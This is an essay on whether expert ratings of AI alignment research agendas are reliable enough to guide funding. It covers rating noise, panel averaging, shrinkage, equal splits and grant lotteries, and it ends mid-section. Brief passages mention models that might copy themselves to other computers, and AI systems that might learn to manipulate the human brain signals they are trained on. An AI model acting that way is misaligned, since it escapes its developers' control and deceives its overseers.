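# How much signal expert judgments of alignment research agendas carry

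## What is judged, and what it means for a judgment to carry signal

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it concerns future systems that are more capable than today's and whose mistakes people might be unable to notice or reverse. Nobody has a settled method, so the field consists of many agendas. Each agenda is a line of work with its own problem, method and account of how success would reduce the risk.

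Researchers pursue dozens of these at once. Four entries in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue from the research group Arb Research, give an idea of the spread:

- Interpretability takes a trained model apart to work out what computation its internal components perform.
- Debate has AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones.
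- Evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests whether a model could, say, help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers.
- Agent foundations looks for mathematical definitions of agency, abstraction and similar ideas, on which a plan for aligning a very powerful system might rest.

### Who does the judging

Grantmakers make the most visible judgments. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered roughly $40 million in early 2025, listed 21 research areas that the funder had picked in consultation with its technical advisors. The funder starred its favourites and used daggers to mark areas where applicants would face a high bar, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI. It acknowledged that the list leaned toward areas its own evaluators knew, and said the list was not meant to identify the objectively most important directions.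 The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, write-ups of possible new projects at Coefficient Giving cover importance, neglectedness and tractability and draw on interviews with outside experts.

Research leads at AI companies decide which teams get staff and computing time. One of them, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said in a 2023 podcast interview (AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*) that experts disagreed a good deal about which directions were most promising. Researchers also judge agendas when they choose what to work on, and the *Shallow review* is intended partly for newcomers making that choice.

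All these people would do better with a long record of which past choices turned out well, but the field can provide very little of one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on models built to show a particular fault. Someone must then judge how much they can infer about real systems from a good result on a proxy. The paper also classes dividing resources among research directions as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria and that human judgment on it is systematically flawed.

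The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about part of the field. He thinks empirical alignment work resembles ordinary science, where experiments can quickly count against a hypothesis. But other people can evaluate conceptual work, such as the original proposal for debate or attempts to formalise agency, only by thinking and arguing about it. He considers the human track record in conceptual work pretty weak, though not worthless. Some conceptual ideas become testable by experiment as models improve.

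But even good experiments mostly give feedback on results, while a funder has to judge whole agendas. An experiment can show that an interpretability tool finds a planted feature, but not how much interpretability will reduce the risk from future systems or what the same money would have bought elsewhere. Feedback on an agenda can also be slow, because fundamental research, as Open Philanthropy notes, often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques.

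### The parts of a rating

A rating is one expert's score for one agenda, area or proposal. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, for instance, asked for scores from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability. A funder wants such scores to track true value, which for this purpose is the amount by which an extra dollar or an extra researcher would reduce the risk. What the funder gets is a sum:

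rating = true value + shared bias + the rater's premises + one-off error

Shared bias is an error that most experts make in the same direction. For example, the whole field may overrate work that produces clean papers. Such a bias matters to a funder only if it favours some agendas over others. Arbuzov (2026) makes this point in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of hiring panels, grant committees and similar bodies. In a contest where the same judges score every entrant, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner.

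Premises are what the rater believes about AI or wants from the research. An expert who expects human-level AI within three years will mark down an agenda that needs fifteen, and will do so again next month. One-off error, which comes from the rater being tired or having just read a brilliant proposal, would not recur.

Arbuzov's model has nearly the same parts, as does the better-known scheme of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their scheme to cancer radiotherapy, defines level noise as a judge's general harshness or leniency, and pattern noise as a judge's own way of reacting to particular cases. Occasion noise is the temporary part of pattern noise, caused by fatigue or haste. In this scheme, a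 rater's premises belong to the lasting part of pattern noise.

The sum above has no separate term for harshness, because a rater who marks everything a point low does no harm if they score every agenda. Harshness does distort the results when different experts score different agendas, as happens if a survey tells people to stick to their own specialty. The premises term also captures some personal bias, because fondness for a former supervisor's project will recur as consistently as a considered belief about AI timelines. Asking the same expert twice separates the lasting part of a rating from the one-off part, but only the expert's reasons can show whether the lasting part comes from a premise or from fondness.

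The reliability of ratings is how closely raters agree with one another, and their validity is how closely the ratings track true value. True value and shared bias both push all the raters in the same direction, so agreement among raters is equally good evidence of either. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land off target so consistently that one could bet on where the next will land. Judges of alignment agendas are in a worse position than spectators at that arcade, because they can see the ratings but not the agendas' true value.

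Agreement can therefore be high while everyone is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light must travel. A poll of those physicists on the most promising research into light would presumably have shown strong agreement. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and then Einstein's special relativity in 1905 corrected the mistake. Alignment researchers may not get a comparable correction in time.

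Erosheva, Martinková and Lee observe in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* that people who study grant review fall back on agreement between reviewers, which they can measure, when they have no gold standard for a good outcome. Agreement is most informative when it is low, because if raters differ widely on the same agenda, most of their ratings must be some way off.

### Putting a number on agreement

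Single-rating reliability (ρ) is the share of the variance in individual ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. Researchers usually report it as an intraclass correlation, which normally falls between 0 and 1.

| Agenda | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Debate | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

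The agenda means differ from the overall mean of 3 by 1, 0 and −1. The squares of those differences add up to 2. Multiplying by the three raters and dividing by the number of agendas less one gives a between-agenda mean square of 3. Within the rows, the squared differences between each score and its own agenda's mean add up to 10, and dividing by 6 (two for each agenda) gives a within-agenda mean square of 1.67. The simplest version of the coefficient, which Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive from a model of true score plus error, is then

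ρ ≈ (3 − 1.67) / (3 + 2 × 1.67) ≈ 0.21

where the 2 in the denominator is the number of raters less one. About a fifth of the variance comes from the agendas, and the rest comes from who happened to be scoring. (Nine scores are of course far too few for a trustworthy estimate.)

The answer also depends on which agendas are on the list. If agent foundations is removed, the same formula gives a value slightly below zero, meaning no detectable reliability, even though the raters' scores haven't changed. Erosheva and colleagues warn about this effect in grant review, where reviewers who can tell good proposals from bad may appear not to agree at all when an analyst looks only at the best ones. A value of ρ applies to a particular set of raters and a particular set of items, so it may not hold for a shorter list.

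A single rating with ρ = 0.2 is a poor guide. Even with no shared bias its correlation with true value is only about 0.45, the square root of 0.2. An average of several ratings does better, because one-off errors and opposing premises partly cancel. If the raters err independently, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the panel reliability, that is, the reliability of the average of k ratings:

r_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

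With ρ = 0.2, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, and the average of sixteen has a reliability of 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes thirty-six raters. Each added rater helps less than the last, but a panel of ordinary size can still turn weak individual ratings into a stable average. Low agreement between individual experts therefore does not settle whether their combined opinion is useful.

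But as raters are added, their average approaches true value plus shared bias. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says that averaging twelve underwriters' assessments of one risk removes the noise but not the bias. Suppose that differences in true value contribute 1 unit of variance to the ratings, shared bias contributes 1, and premises and one-off error together contribute 8, all independently. Then ρ is 2/10, or 0.2, and the average of sixteen raters has a reliability of 0.8 but correlates with true value at only 0.63. The reliability would still be 0.8 if the 2 units from true value and shared bias were divided differently, but the correlation would be 0.89 if both came from true value and zero if both came from shared bias.

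Independence is a strong assumption too. Arbuzov calculates that averaging twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, though it cuts one-off noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. A funder who recruits sixteen experts from one school of thought has the same problem. Averaging doesn't cancel the premises they share, so if those premises are mistaken, they bias the result even as measured agreement rises. Recruiting from several schools avoids that, but the average then depends partly on how many people the funder invited from each school.

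### From ratings to budgets

Suppose a funder has $9 million for the three agendas in the table. An equal split ignores the scores and gives each agenda $3 million. Face-value allocation divides the money as if the ratings were exactly right. If budgets are proportional to the mean scores, interpretability gets $4 million, debate $3 million and agent foundations $2 million.

Shrinkage lies between the two, pulling each estimate toward the overall average in proportion to its unreliability. The three-rater panel has a reliability of about 0.44, so each agenda's score keeps 0.44 of its distance from the mean. The scores of 4, 3 and 2 become 3.44, 3 and 2.56, and proportional budgets become $3.44 million, $3 million and $2.56 million. A reliability of 1 would leave the face-value budgets unchanged, and a reliability of 0 would produce the equal split.

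Shrinkage is useful because a top score is usually partly luck. If one rater with ρ = 0.2 scores ten agendas, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point and no shared bias, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the average. By Arbuzov's formula for the overestimate of a selected item, about 1.2 of those points will be error. Shrinkage matters to a funder who sets budgets by how far ahead each agenda seems to be, or who compares an agenda rated by thirty people with one rated by three. When all the scores are equally reliable, it makes no difference to a funder who gives everything to the top agenda, because it doesn't change the ranking.

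Shrinking scores by their reliability does not correct for shared bias, because reliability counts that bias as if it were true value. In the example with 1 unit of true value and 1 of shared bias, sixteen raters have a panel reliability of 0.8, so the funder would keep 0.8 of each agenda's lead over the average. The funder should keep only 0.4, and averaging more ratings would not reveal the error.

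How much weight ratings deserve thus depends on the relative size of the four parts, and people who guess those sizes differently reach different conclusions. Some would spread effort evenly because they think the ratings reveal so little about true value that an equal split does at least as well as a weighted one. Others think even a weak signal is worth using once it is averaged over enough experts and suitably shrunk, so they would weight by ratings. A third group attributes most of the disagreement among experts to differing premises, and would have a funder find out which beliefs and goals divide them and take a position on those before averaging any ratings.

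## The case for spreading effort roughly evenly

Researchers who favour spreading effort usually want the AI safety field to keep many agendas going rather than stake most of its money and people on the few that look best today. Hardly anyone argues that every agenda should get exactly the same share. The evidence for an equal split comes from finance, where investors who divided their money equally have often done as well as those who used elaborate models. As a compromise, some research funders have experts reject the weak proposals, then choose among some or all of the rest by lottery.

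### Why a field might spread its bets

One researcher can reasonably work on whichever agenda looks best, because nobody can master ten agendas and one person's choice barely changes what the rest of the field does. Some AI safety researchers argue that a whole field should not choose this way. If most people rank the agendas alike and all join the top one, the field has no developed alternative when that agenda fails. They think AI safety made roughly this mistake when it concentrated early on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

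These researchers emphasize that experts cannot say how quickly AI will advance, what the first very powerful systems will look like, or which problems will prove the worst. A broad portfolio lets the field work on several possibilities at once, and some of that work may show which is right. It also lets researchers pursue their hunches without first having to convince everyone else. A few grants will probably produce most of the benefit, but nobody can identify them beforehand, so funders should make many grants that each have a real chance of being among them.

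Another argument for an even split treats safety as the product of several factors. Suppose safety equals the effort on three factors multiplied together, and the field has nine units of effort. Putting seven units on one factor and one on each of the others gives 7 × 1 × 1 = 7. Putting three on each gives 27, the highest possible result, and ignoring any factor gives zero. But the factors that advocates have in mind include the cost of making a system safe and the safety culture of the company that builds it, as well as technical methods. Two technical agendas are often closer to substitutes. If interpretability could reliably reveal when a model is lying, the field would need debate less, and neglecting debate would not erase the gains from interpretability.

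Advocates of breadth suggest a few big bets and many small ones rather than equal shares. They would give nothing to ideas with no real connection to catastrophic risk, even if people in universities and companies present those ideas as safety work. Somebody has to decide which ideas to exclude and which bets should be big, so a broad portfolio still depends on expert judgment.

Critics object to the comparison with an investment portfolio. An investor diversifies to make returns steadier and will accept a somewhat lower average return in exchange. A funder who wants to lower the probability of a catastrophe has no reason to make that trade. That funder should put each dollar and each researcher wherever they lower the probability most. Whether this leads to a broad portfolio depends on how progress responds to effort.

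Suppose either of two agendas would be enough to prevent a disaster, they succeed or fail independently, and each has a 20% chance of success if it gets all ten available research teams. If an agenda with five teams would still have a 14% chance, splitting the teams evenly gives a 26% chance that at least one agenda succeeds. If an agenda with five teams would have only a 6% chance, splitting them gives about 12%, so the funder should give all ten teams to one agenda.

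Critics can argue that the second ten people in an agenda might achieve more than the first ten. Research is very hard to do alone, and a new agenda needs tools and colleagues before it can make progress. Some methods may also reduce the risk only once they are fully mature, in which case a dozen half-finished ones would be worth very little. Returns must diminish eventually, but AI safety is small compared with the rest of machine learning, and its larger agendas may not have reached that point. People also have different strengths. A researcher who is far better at interpretability than at anything else should probably do interpretability, whatever an ideal portfolio would contain.

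The critics accept one benefit of variety, which is that working on several agendas teaches the field which ones are promising. Their case against the analogy is good, but much of the argument for breadth still holds. Crowding matters even to a funder who doesn't care about variance. If a thousand people follow the same ranking, the last to join the favourite agenda will add less than they would have elsewhere. Researchers who consider where everyone else is working would spread out to some extent without being told to.

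### Many shots on goal

AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, published in 2023, makes a more specific argument for breadth. AE Studio is a software consultancy that had put its profits into brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect a person's brain to a machine, before it turned to alignment. It argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the range of plausible agendas, and that the popular ones may be local maxima: the best in their neighbourhood, but worse than something further off that nobody has tried. (The company's later survey post, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, repeats the suggestion about the field's current favourites.)

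The company supports this with a small probability model. Let each neglected approach i have a probability p_i of being crucial to progress, and treat the approaches as independent. Then

P(at least one is crucial) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If 100 approaches each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 such approaches, it is above 99%. AE Studio concludes that the field should try many approaches.

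AE Studio made up the 1% as an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 0.1% each, a hundred approaches have only about a 10% chance of including a crucial one. The result also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose there is an even chance that all the neglected approaches fail for some common reason, such as powerful AI arriving before any of them can mature, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the probability that at least one is crucial falls from 63% to 43%.

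A hundred approaches need a hundred teams, and the model also leaves out what those teams would have achieved on existing agendas. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time-equivalent people work on AE Studio's agenda. The company's original post listed ten ideas, so an equal split would give each idea one and a half people.

The model treats a failed approach as worth zero, but readers of the post pointed out that some approaches could do harm. One commenter thought that AE Studio's proposal to train AI systems on signals from human brains would encourage the systems to manipulate those signals. AE Studio agreed that many of its ideas were double-edged, but expected any contribution it made to dangerous capabilities to be negligible compared with what others were already doing. Someone in the same discussion remarked that some approaches are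 neglected for good reason. Neglect is weak evidence of low value if many competent people have considered an idea and passed it over, but it is no evidence if nobody has considered it.

AE Studio, too, asks for a broad range of ideas, not equal effort on each. It wants ideas that are plausible as well as neglected, it planned to have experts review readers' suggestions, and it chose its own ten ideas partly because they suited its staff.

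### The 1/N portfolio

The case for a strict equal split depends instead on showing that people who try to improve on equal shares tend to do worse. The best-known evidence of this comes from the stock market.

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the mean and variance of a portfolio's return should divide money among risky assets. The calculation requires each asset's expected return, variance, and covariance with every other asset. Investors don't know these numbers, so they estimate them from past returns. With 25 assets, they need 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. Doubling the number of assets to 50 raises the number of variances and covariances to 1,275.

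DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 versions of this method with the rule of putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets. Several of the versions were designed to cope with errors in the estimates. They used seven sets of monthly returns and judged each portfolio on months after those used to build it. None of the 14 versions was consistently better than 1/N on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility), the certainty-equivalent return (the guaranteed return an investor would consider just as good), and turnover (how much trading the strategy required).

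The study's working-paper version, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), explains the result with an extreme example. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. They are practically the same asset, and the right answer is to put half the money in each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. With equal volatilities, Markowitz's formula weights each asset by its own expected return minus 0.99 times the other's:

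- First asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- Second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

The two weights add up to 0.17. Dividing each by that total gives 635% for the first asset and −535% for the second, so the investor would have to borrow and sell more than five times their wealth in one asset to buy more of the other, which is nearly identical. An error of one percentage point produced this absurd portfolio, and DeMiguel and colleagues found even more extreme weights when they applied the method to real data.

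They also calculated how much data the basic Markowitz method would need to beat 1/N. With values typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months of returns for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors normally use 60 or 120. Errors in the expected returns did much more damage than errors in the covariances. The best of the 14 models by Sharpe ratio ignored expected returns, minimised variance and ruled out short selling (the borrowing and selling in the example), but its advantage over 1/N was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets.

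Popular retellings turn the 6,000 months into a rule of thumb. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes one that tells investors to wait about five hundred years before switching to the complicated method, and says the academic research behind the story is messier. DeMiguel and colleagues offered 1/N as a benchmark that any cleverer strategy ought to beat, and stated that they were not advocating it. They expected optimisation to win when the investor has a long run of data and few assets to choose among, and the true optimum would earn much more than equal shares.

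Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that studies favouring equal weighting (1/N) had tested optimisation unfairly. Those studies estimated expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible forecasts, such as that stocks will keep losing money after five bad years. With longer samples, or even crude but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Looking back in 2025, under the same title, they wrote that equal weighting implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless.

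That last claim goes too far, because an investor can believe that the information is worth something and still doubt that a given formula will use it well. But both sides blame the poor results of optimised portfolios on the estimates of expected returns, and DeMiguel and colleagues called for better ones. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising. The case for 1/N thus depends on how well the investor can forecast and how strongly the chosen rule reacts to a bad forecast.

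### What carries over to research funding

A research funder's rule is usually far less sensitive to errors than Markowitz's. Funders cannot give an agenda a negative budget. In the earlier example of a $9 million budget, with mean scores of 4, 3 and 2, face-value allocation gave interpretability $4 million. If the raters had overrated interpretability by another full point, it would have received $4.5 million. That error does some harm, but far less than a swing from 50% to 635%. A funder who gives everything to the top-rated agenda is much more exposed, since a small error can redirect the whole budget, so the lesson of the 1/N study applies more strongly to that funder.

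Stocks also differ from research agendas in having market prices. When investors expect a company to do well, they bid up its shares, which lowers the return that later buyers can expect. An investor who buys a bit of everything therefore benefits from many other people's judgment, and stocks seldom differ wildly in value for money. Several of the datasets in the 1/N study consisted of whole industries or national stock indexes, which are even more alike. Alignment research has no such market, so a useless agenda can cost as much per researcher as an excellent one. If nine agendas each do one unit of good per dollar and a tenth does ten, an equal split averages 1.9 units per dollar, while a funder who could identify the best agenda would get 10. When agendas differ this much in value, even a little information about which are better may be worth using.

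Funding alignment research differs from investing in other ways that favour equal shares. An investor with 120 months of data has 120 actual returns for each asset, while a funder of alignment research has a few experts' scores and rarely a measured result. An investor's thousandth dollar in a large index earns the same return as the first, so the only drawback of concentrating is less steady returns. A research agenda that already has plenty of money may have little use for more.

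An equal split depends on how someone has divided the field into agendas, a problem that investors also have in a milder form. Suppose a funder has $12 million and lists four agendas, one of which is interpretability. Each gets $3 million. If someone then decides that interpretability is really three agendas, its total rises to $6 million and each of the other agendas drops to $2 million, even though nobody has learned anything about the value of the work. Whoever draws up the list makes the judgments that an equal split was supposed to avoid, often without noticing.

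### Screening first, then drawing lots

A more moderate proposal uses expert judgment for the decisions that experts can make and chance for the rest. In AI safety the idea goes back at least to *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017), which suggested in passing that grantmakers might filter proposals for quality and then hold a lottery. Krakovna thought the field should hedge across different assumptions about future AI systems, so that at least some researchers would turn out to be right. A plain lottery would achieve this only roughly, because if most of the proposals that pass the filter share the same assumptions, most of the winners will too.

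The microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, worked out a fuller version for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where some institutes were funding only about one application in ten. Reviewers would decide which applications had merit, and a computer would draw the winners from that pool. If there was money for 10% of applications, the pool might contain the top 20% to 30%. Losers could enter the same application again four months later. Each researcher could have only one application in a draw, and new investigators could have a separate draw with better odds.

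Fang and Casadevall's proposal assumes that experts can recognise bad applications but cannot rank the good ones. They cite studies in which reviewers' scores were poor predictors of how productive the better NIH grants would be, but they state without citing evidence that experts can weed out the bad ones. They also compare reviewers to fund managers, very few of whom consistently beat the market, though the point about prices makes this comparison weaker than it looks. They want a lottery mainly because it would be fairer. When money is scarce, one hostile reviewer can stop an application from being funded, and a lottery would reduce that power and the room for favouritism.

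A lottery gives every qualifying alignment proposal the same chance of funding, and so the same share on average, but unlike an equal split, it gives the winners enough money to do the work. Dividing a budget equally among forty proposals might leave every team too small to achieve anything, as critics of spreading effort fear. Funding ten of the forty, drawn at random, avoids that. If the funder also keeps track of the losers, it can compare funded and unfunded proposals that differed only by luck and find out what its grants changed.

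The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly, and only near the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe a statistical method for deciding which proposals are close enough to draw lots. They treat each score as the sum of an overall average, the underlying quality of the proposal, the habits of the assessor (some are stricter than others) and random error. From all the scores together, they estimate how likely it is that each proposal is better than each of its rivals. If θ stands for underlying quality, the expected rank of proposal i is

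ER_i = 1 + Σ Pr(θ_i ≤ θ_k), summed over all the other proposals k

Suppose proposal A has a 70% chance of being better than proposal B and a 90% chance of being better than proposal C, while B has an 80% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, B's is 1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. The gap between A and B is small because the assessors have not clearly separated them.

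The funder then sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It gives each proposal's rank a 50% credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing the true rank. It funds proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line, rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it, and enters the rest in the draw.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on 79 fellowship applications from February 2020 that referees had found neither clearly fundable nor clearly weak. There was money for 32. The method would have awarded 28 fellowships outright and assigned the other four by lottery among eight applicants. Three of the five panels would have needed no lottery.

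Large panels are part of the reason so few cases came down to luck. Individual assessors had a reliability of only 0.31 to 0.50, but the panels had between 14 and 29 members. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel of 14 assessors, each with a reliability of 0.33, has a reliability of about 0.87. The choice of interval also mattered, since a 95% interval would have sent many more applicants into the draw than the 50% interval did. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial.

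The Swiss method relies less on random draws as scores become more reliable, and perfectly reliable scores would require none. If the scores were worthless, every interval would cross the funding line and all proposals would have roughly the same chance. A panel of three experts rating twenty alignment agendas would probably produce less reliable scores than the Swiss panels did. The method cannot detect bias that the experts share, and neither can measures of panel reliability.

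### What the trials have found

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, runs the largest recent trial. Since 2022, its Fellows have judged which applications for small grants of up to £10,000 meet a quality threshold, and a random draw has selected the recipients from those that do. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100, and about 60% of them passed the threshold. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

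Some of that growth could have happened anyway, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...?*, compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that he had not expected the announcement of a lottery to encourage applications from people who would previously have ruled themselves out. He also said that more projects which "go against the stream" were winning support.

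An alignment funder looking for unfamiliar agendas would find that encouraging, since a wider pool of applicants may bring some in. But a larger pool also means more applications to check against the threshold, and one aim of the trial was to reduce the burden on assessors. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If about 60% passed the threshold again, applicants who reached the draw had roughly a one in three chance of an award.

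Nobody yet knows whether the British Academy's lottery, which chooses at random among applications above a threshold, funds better or worse research than experts would have picked. The grants run for up to two years, so the Academy decided that a three-year trial was too short to judge outcomes and extended it to 2028. Until then, the results cover only who applies and who wins.

One German scheme held its lottery before peer review, rather than after it as is usual, so reviewers read only the proposals that were drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) reports greater representation of women, lower estimated costs, and acceptance of the arrangement by both applicants and reviewers. The data are observational, so something other than the lottery may explain the differences. A funder short of qualified reviewers might still like the design,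 because it can set the number of reviews in advance. But most proposals, perhaps including the best one, are rejected without any expert having read them.

### Objections to drawing lots

Some objections to lotteries are political. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) supported them but thought that agency staff and politicians found them unpalatable, and noted that only New Zealand's Health Research Council had used one at the time. Several other funders have since adopted them, including the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Austrian Science Fund. Heyard and colleagues cite a survey in which most applicants to the New Zealand scheme agreed with random selection. The resistance has evidently softened, although the narrow intervals in Switzerland suggest that it still limits how much funders leave to chance.

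Applicants might also put less thought into their plans if luck decides the result. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, an opinion article, calls this concern highly convincing and adds that researchers take pride in having their peers judge them. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* counts shorter preparation as a possible benefit, since it leaves more time for research. Whether less preparation helps depends on what applicants would cut. Polishing the prose of a proposal does little for the work, but working out how an agenda would reduce the risk from advanced AI is part of the research, so a funder would not want applicants to do less of it.

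Interrupted funding is a greater worry for agendas than for single projects. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* lists several advantages of random allocation but warns that it could hurt large research groups most, because they suffer most from gaps in funding. Archive work that needs a £10,000 grant can wait for the next draw, but an alignment team that has spent three years building tools and training people may break up if it loses once, and most of what the earlier grants paid for would be lost. A funder could avoid this by drawing lots only for new agendas and judging existing ones on their progress, but it would then be relying on expert ratings again to allocate most of its budget.

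The screening stage also relies on expert judgments. Fang and Casadevall assume in their case for a draw that reviewers can recognise weak proposals, but most experts either consider the agendas that AE Studio wants to rescue weak or have never considered them. If experts share a prejudice against an unfamiliar agenda, they will reject it before the draw. Lowering the threshold would let more such agendas through, along with more that should be rejected.

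## The case for weighting agendas by expert ratings

An equal split needs someone to draw up the list of agendas, and a lottery usually needs someone to reject the weak proposals. People who favour weighting by ratings argue that expert judgment should also guide how much each agenda gets. If experts can tell a serious agenda from a hopeless one, they can probably also tell a very good one from a fair one, though with many mistakes. And if the best agendas are worth many times as much as the ordinary ones, even a weak signal of which ones are best is worth using.

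Some grantmakers think the differences are that large. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) advises newcomers to compare every project with a bar, the least value per dollar they would accept. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good gains as much as spending another $9 million at the bar. Correctly funding a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, or rejecting one that is half as good, gains the equivalent of only $500,000. He also thinks the choice between areas matters more than the choice within them, because the next project in a great area is worth far more than ten times the next one in a mediocre area. If he is right, a funder who splits money equally gives up the choice that matters most.

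He warns that he reached many of these views by reasoning, without much experience to test them. The ratios also come from the kind of judgment whose accuracy is in question. A grantmaker whose estimates contain a lot of error will see large differences even among projects of equal value.

Experts also know things that a score leaves out. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, draws on two and a half years of making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. A grantmaker there could ask an applicant to expand one part of a plan and cut another, or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Some projects began when a grantmaker noticed a gap and looked for someone to fill it. He adds that the best grants are often obvious only to someone who has spent months in a subfield and must then explain them to the senior people who approve the money. Splitting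 funding equally doesn't use this knowledge. But he estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and he regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

### Betting on one person's judgment

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy, makes the best-known case for trusting a specialist. It starts from expected value. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder who wants to do the most good should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. Karnofsky suspects that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

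Karnofsky would also keep the number of decision-makers small. He thinks that when many people with different views have to compromise, they will probably choose something defensible, but he doubts they will choose anything extraordinary. He would eventually leave each cause's grants largely to the best-informed member of staff, who would consult outside experts but need not follow them. He does not require strong evidence or expert consensus, since ideas that have both tend to attract other funders. But he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the funder. Where experts disagree, he wants the funder to be willing to take a side.

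Supporters of this approach can point to MATS, a research fellowship. According to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, whose account Hazell repeats, the funder first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. But a funder's favourite success is weak evidence of how often its grants succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to measure that rate and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. MATS also trains people for many agendas, so its success is better evidence that grantmakers can spot a promising organisation than that they can rank lines of research.

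A single judge's decision fully reflects that person's premises and one-off errors, and may reflect their friendships too. Karnofsky acknowledged that staff were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants, but he thought excluding those people would be too great a loss. He relied instead on disclosing the connections and seeking out opposing views.

Stein-Perlman also warns that if several funders could have supported a project and declined, a funder who then says yes should worry that the others knew something. He suggests asking them, which brings other experts' opinions back into the decision.

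### Averaging scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many to individual researchers. In the year to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 applications, for a total of about $9.1 million. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a new Transformative AI Fund is replacing the LTFF.

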